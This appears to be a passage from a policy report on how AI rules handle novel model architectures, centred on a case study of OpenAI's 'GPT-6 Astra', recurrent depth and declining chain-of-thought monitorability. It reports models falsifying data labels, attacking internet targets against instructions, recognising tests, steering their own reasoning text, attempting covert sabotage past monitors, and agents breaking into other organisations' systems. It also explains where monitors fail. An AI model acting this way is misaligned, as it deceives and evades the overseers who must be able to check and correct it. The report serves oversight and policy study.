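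AI developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework that automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning may be enough at first, but that a model may need further safeguards if it can reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor. This stated an architectural assumption that others had left hidden. Two months later, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if adequate safeguards were not ready.

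### The state of standards work

Standards could supply the technical detail that laws leave out, but they are slow to write. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delay among the reasons for amending the Act. Under the amendment, the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

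Companies also need time to implement standards after publication. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) found that the original timetable would give them about six months, when they needed at least 12. It also found that some participants have more influence than others in the committees that write the standards. A small company with an unusual architecture may therefore have no representative on a committee that chooses a test its product cannot take. The European request covers high-risk systems, so the resulting standards would not by themselves fix the Code's clauses on frontier models.

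International standards typically take about three years to develop, and ISO reviews them every five years. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use and need special consideration, but it leaves the company to decide what that consideration should be.

NIST has done the most work on systems with multiple agents. In August 2025 it proposed separate security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public input on securing agents in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards in February. This work mainly covers security, how agents identify themselves and how they connect to other software. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also signed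 agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST works faster than the international bodies, but its AI Risk Management Framework took about 18 months from the first call for comments to publication. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons would double five times in that period. None of these bodies appears to have published a standard on latent reasoning.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the quickest timetable. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, four months after signing. The White House says these controls should monitor the alignment of models "around critical areas" and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*,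 a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

That wording specifies results, so it could apply to any architecture, with or without memory or readable reasoning. It also leaves every technical choice to the companies. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement.

The signatories must also hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's provisions a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor without a standard to apply may only check that the company did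 what it planned to do.

### The routes judged by the seven features

The table applies the seven features drawn from the vehicle exemptions to one main example of each route. The example for revision is a delegated act under Article 51(3).

| Feature | Equivalence: Measure 6.2 | Comparison: Appendix 2 | Disclosure: Model Report | Exclusion: ISO/IEC 42001 | Revision: Article 51(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
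| Burden of proof | Provider, which also decides | Provider, which also decides | Provider; no approval needed | Company; auditor checks | Commission |
| Yardstick | A stated security objective | An earlier model | Provider's own risk criteria | Company's risk assessment | The state of the art |
| Cap on use | None | None | None | None | Does not apply |
| Expiry | None | Six months after the reference model loses its status | None, but updates are due | Three years for a certificate | None |
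| Duty to report data | In the Model Report | Less than for other models | The whole point of the route | To the auditor | None |
| Public comment | None | None | None | None | Normally four weeks on a draft |
| Path to a permanent rule | Recital (f), with no procedure | None | Informal, through the AI Office | None | The change is permanent |

No clause in the Code limits the number of users according to how unfamiliar a design is. Nuro could build at most 5,000 vehicles while regulators learned how they behaved, but a provider can offer a latent-reasoning model to hundreds of millions of people on its first day. The Code mentions staged access as one possible safety mitigation, so a provider may choose to start with few users.

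Outside decisions are more common than the table suggests, though most concern which rules apply. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the computation threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics exceptionally keep it from posing systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Code's chairs asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, which suggests they doubted that the existing process would be rapid or reliable. A new Article 2(13), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, allows limits on certain AI Act duties where another product law protects people equally well. The Commission will decide on these limits by August 2027, by comparing laws rather than designs.

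Article 46 is closer to a vehicle exemption. A national authority can, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, allow a high-risk system onto the market for a limited period before its conformity assessment is complete. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions for six months and to extend the test once. Both provisions are temporary and involve an authority, but neither helps the developer of a general-purpose model whose architecture does not fit a clause in the Code.

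A US executive order of June 2026 gave NIST and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models (Defense One, 2026). The tests concern cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models the order covers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for these models in August but did not publish it. In June the administration had also forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access through export controls, a use of those controls that the think tank calls unprecedented.

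These decisions have real force, unlike the Code's self-assessments, but outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark for hidden assumptions. If the benchmark starts every task in a clean session, a developer of agents with long-term memory may never learn that the result means little for its agents.

When a model's design does not fit, these AI rules mostly require the provider to disclose the difference or to judge equivalence for itself. Decisions by outside bodies are mainly about scope or emergencies. The rules rarely set expiry dates and almost never cap use.

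### The case for rules that need fewer exemptions

A defender of these rules could call the comparison with cars unfair. GM needed an exemption because a standard required a brake pedal, whereas no AI rule requires a chain of thought. Measure 5.1 of the Code lists safety mitigations only as examples, so a provider can replace any of them with something better the same day. GM waited 32 months for an answer about the Origin and never got one. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House accord a positive step toward a self-regulation standard but says it leaves questions open.

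A petition system would need officials who can judge a new architecture, and a unit of 36 people could soon have a queue like NHTSA's. Detailed requirements written in 2025 would also have locked in that year's designs. If the Code had required every model to write out its reasoning, it would have blocked safer designs along with riskier ones.

The argument for leaving the method open is strongest where someone can measure the result. Once a car's stopping distance is known, the design of its brake pedal hardly matters. Similarly, a company can count how many copies of its weights it has lost track of, so Measure 6.2 can safely leave the method open. Nobody can yet measure with comparable confidence how likely a model is to deceive its overseers. For that risk, "appropriate" mitigation means whatever the provider can justify, and the justification may rest on an assumption that doesn't hold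 for the new design.

Flexible rules also remove the trigger for outside review. Nuro could not lawfully sell the R2 without an exemption, so it petitioned NHTSA, which asked what a mirror was for, invited objections and attached reporting duties. A provider that moves to latent reasoning can lawfully release its model without asking anyone, so no docket opens and nobody outside the company gets to object to how it chooses to evaluate the model.

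## A worked case: GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and didn't need anyone's approval for the model's architecture. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more reasoning between one readable word and the next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

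Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours, calling the reporting "confused". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces his statement.

That statement does not confirm recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra reuses its layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

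### How a looped transformer works

Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. Data goes through all the layers in order twice before the model produces each token, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of calculation from 22 layers' worth of weights. This takes less memory than a model with 44 separate layers but about as much calculation. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two rounds because a third brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes per token.

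The loop runs between tokens, so a looped model can still write a long chain of thought, as Astra does. Kahn's article describes the final answer as such a model's only readable output, but that would be true only of a looped model that didn't write out its reasoning.

Developers want loops because looped models get more from the same resources. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A September 2026 paper that Raschka describes found that looping reduced the computing power needed for training by about 7 to 18 percent. This lower range is safer to rely on because the comparison held the calculation per token, the number of weights and the working memory roughly equal.

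Some designs also let the operator choose the number of loops after training. Researchers trained one model with a varying number of loops so that it could later run with 8, 32 or 64. Its performance on a simple sentence-completion test stopped improving after about 8 loops, but its performance in mathematics and programming benefited from more. Greenblatt noted that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops is adjustable in this way and set low for now.

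### What OpenAI disclosed about monitorability

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. In the full system card, OpenAI describes tests with three monitors. One read only the chain of thought, another read only the model's actions and outputs, and the third read everything. Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor could read the chain of thought, and easier when it could read only actions and outputs.

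Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two sets of tests, because Astra gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the testers had influenced.

Astra also had much more control over its chain of thought. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about the text 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. OpenAI concluded that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning, but Astra can do far more of those tasks than earlier models could.

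### Capability or architecture

Pachocki wrote that monitorability is getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, also attributed the decline to more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* He warned that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Raschka offers some support for their explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens to perform about as well, presumably because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to write down. Astra's shorter reasoning could have the same cause.

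In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it did not extend that assurance to what Astra can do without a chain of thought. It also found that the two abilities had risen together, and in November it reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Architecture may therefore have contributed indirectly to the greater control, even if general capability accounts for most of the increase. The cleanest test, which only OpenAI can run for Astra, would be to train two versions on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare what they can do without text at the same overall ability.

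"Within a factor of two" may also be less reassuring than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. Twice as many layers would then multiply that length by about six:

2^(ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The post warns that the estimate is uncertain and that repeating a layer probably helps less than adding one. It also cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests. If the estimate and the calculation are both right, the extra depth would help Astra much more with mathematics than with deceiving an overseer.

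Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Any such line was informal, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice on architectures left room for exceptions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless".

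Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Astra's modest depth does not resolve that concern, which depends on whether more loops keep improving large models. If the gains fade as quickly as they did for Nanbeige, competitors will have little reason to add loops, but nobody has published that result for a model of Astra's size.

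### What the rules required and who could refuse

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it had to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time Astra went on the EU market. The report had to mention any loops, and arguably the fall in monitorability too. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for hacking ability, so it could hardly qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model and therefore needed the full risk assessment.

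If the AI Office accepted an interim report on 3 September, the description of the architecture was not due until the 24th. By then Astra would have been in use for three weeks.

Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Under the Code, developers address a version of that request in Model Reports, but these go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's report mentions recurrent depth. Neither Kahn nor Gizmodo mentions a response from any regulator, though both wrote within days of the launch, possibly before a full report was due.

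OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards even for use inside the company because of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, restricted access to them and introduced alignment tests that could block internal use. It also monitored all work in which Astra used tools, including the chain of thought, and paused any work that did not comply. In OpenAI's account, Astra's architecture played no part in triggering these measures. The company was therefore relying more heavily on monitoring just as the chain of thought, one of its main sources of evidence, was becoming less informative. It also monitored Astra's actions, which makes up for some of the loss.

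Astra needed only OpenAI's approval to go on sale. The AI Office could evaluate the model and restrict it afterwards, but the AI Act did not require the office's approval beforehand. The US government had shown that it could intervene when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, but it had no duty to examine a model's design.

### A limit without a number

OpenAI promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". Alignment generalization means that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. OpenAI said it would share more about its approach in the coming months.

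Without a measure and a number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell when it has reached the limit. If the limit were 50 percent on the test of control over the chain of thought, Astra would already have exceeded it. At 70 percent, the next model could be noticeably worse and still pass. OpenAI would need a fixed reference, such as Sol, so that small declines between successive models could not add up unnoticed. OpenAI would also decide whether its new evidence justified using the exception.

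The promise still has some value, because critics can hold OpenAI to it. It would have more if the company wrote a precise limit into its Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 would then require the company to comply. The lack of a precise limit may matter soon. The November study's summary gives no limit, but it predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

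### Astra as an exemption request

If OpenAI had needed an exemption, as Nuro did for a vehicle without mirrors, the relevant assumption would have been that a model cannot carry out a seriously harmful plan without writing down enough of it for a monitor to notice. The request should have covered any weakening of that assumption, whatever the cause. The authority could then have protected people without first settling whether Pachocki or his critics are right about the architecture.

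The outcome would depend largely on which comparison is used. NHTSA compared Nuro's vehicle with the same vehicle plus mirrors. A similar comparison between Astra and an unlooped version of itself would leave out whatever part of the decline came from greater capability, which might be most of it. A better comparison would be how often OpenAI's whole monitoring system misses serious harmful actions by Astra and by Sol on the same tasks.

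OpenAI's best evidence is that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour if it relied on a chain of thought that had become less informative. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because actions such as deleting data leave a trace and Astra's actions were, if anything, easier to read. When OpenAI told Astra to attempt sabotage in secret, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly every successful attempt, but the system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give such attempts its most urgent alert.

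That is enough for a temporary exemption, though not for a permanent finding that Astra is as easy to oversee as Sol. Reasonable conditions would be:

- OpenAI may not increase the model's depth, including by changing a setting, without a new decision.
- It keeps monitoring actions as well as text wherever Astra uses tools.
- Outside evaluators receive the full chains of thought and repeat the tests every three months, including with memory from earlier sessions.
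- OpenAI reports serious flags each month, along with any incident that its monitors missed.
- Always-on agents built on Astra, such as dots, have a limited number of users until those memory tests are complete.

The exemption should expire after six months, which matches the Code's usual schedule for updated reports on the most capable models. It should not pass automatically to a successor model.

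The AI Office is the natural body to decide, because it receives the Model Report and can restrict a model. Its evaluation unit is small, so it would need help. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has already tested Astra, could advise but has no power to refuse anything.

### How many clean runs would be enough

OpenAI would have the burden of proof. Suppose the authority wants 95 percent confidence that a particular serious failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

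(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Setting 3/n equal to 1 in 10,000 gives n = 30,000, so OpenAI would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure would raise the number of runs needed to about 47,000.

Results in the system card show how far existing tests are from this standard. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The second result gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700, but only for that prompt, since the rate without the explanation was about 1 in 590. In a different simulation, the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets on the internet in 2 of 500 runs, although the instructions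 prohibited it. This gives an upper bound of about 1.3 percent, more than 100 times the target.

The formula also assumes that a test run resembles real use. That assumption fails if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. If half of 30,000 clean runs were uninformative for this reason, the other 15,000 would support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000. Discarding the runs in which Astra mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model that writes less may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo concluded that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

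Memory makes the runs less independent. Suppose a tester uses 300 saved memory files and runs each one 100 times. If failure depends entirely on the file's contents, the 30,000 runs contain only 300 independent observations, and seeing no failures shows only that fewer than about 1 percent of such files cause them. Testing in fresh sessions avoids this problem but provides little evidence about an agent with months of notes.

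### Proposals for outside checks

A week after the launch, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for companies to report regularly on the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest run of calculation between readable points. An outside body would verify the figures. The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside experts would also see unredacted results from monitorability tests and run their own, perhaps every six months. Each company would publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability.

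This would have improved on Pachocki's one-line statement, which nobody outside OpenAI could check. But Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines depth using the intended settings, so a company whose model has Greenblatt's dial could report a low figure. Companies should also report the greatest depth at which the model works well.

Redwood also suggests comparing a model's score without a chain of thought with its overall score. If a new design raises the score without a chain of thought much more than past improvements did for the same overall gain, the architecture is a likely cause. This evidence is missing from the dispute over Astra. draganover similarly proposes that every leading developer publish, as OpenAI has, how perplexity relates to what its models can do without written reasoning.

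Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". The Frontier Model Forum already offers general advice, so a standard would be useful mainly if it set numbers and test conditions. A standard would also reduce the pressure on a cautious company to copy a less cautious competitor. Its weakness is that the companies most affected would probably write it. Pachocki has since called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

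*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability. It cites the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into or misused other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, since Greenblatt wrote that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo. The argument applies even if Astra is better behaved than Sol, because investigators need a record of the failures that still happen. However, a court could hold a company liable for damage without knowing why its agent acted, and action logs would still show what the agent did. Readable reasoning matters most when the dispute is over whether harm was an accident, or whether the developer should have foreseen it.

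The tests may be a small part of what these proposals would cost. At an illustrative price of $5 a run, 30,000 runs would cost $150,000. Giving up loops would cost far more, since the savings Raschka describes would be worth roughly $70 million to $180 million on a $1 billion training run.

Redwood concedes that its reports would reveal some intellectual property. A depth figure could help a competitor guess how many layers and loops a model has. To limit this, Redwood suggests that verifiers who don't see the architecture could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Companies could also publish depth as a rough multiple of an open model's, which is close to what Pachocki did voluntarily.

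The most serious objection to a limit on depth is that it could lock developers into today's designs. It might block a deeper model whose internal states people had learned to read, while allowing shallow models that need less written reasoning each year. If Pachocki is right, the limit would also have missed most of Astra's decline. A large rise in depth is therefore a better reason to require new tests than to refuse a model.
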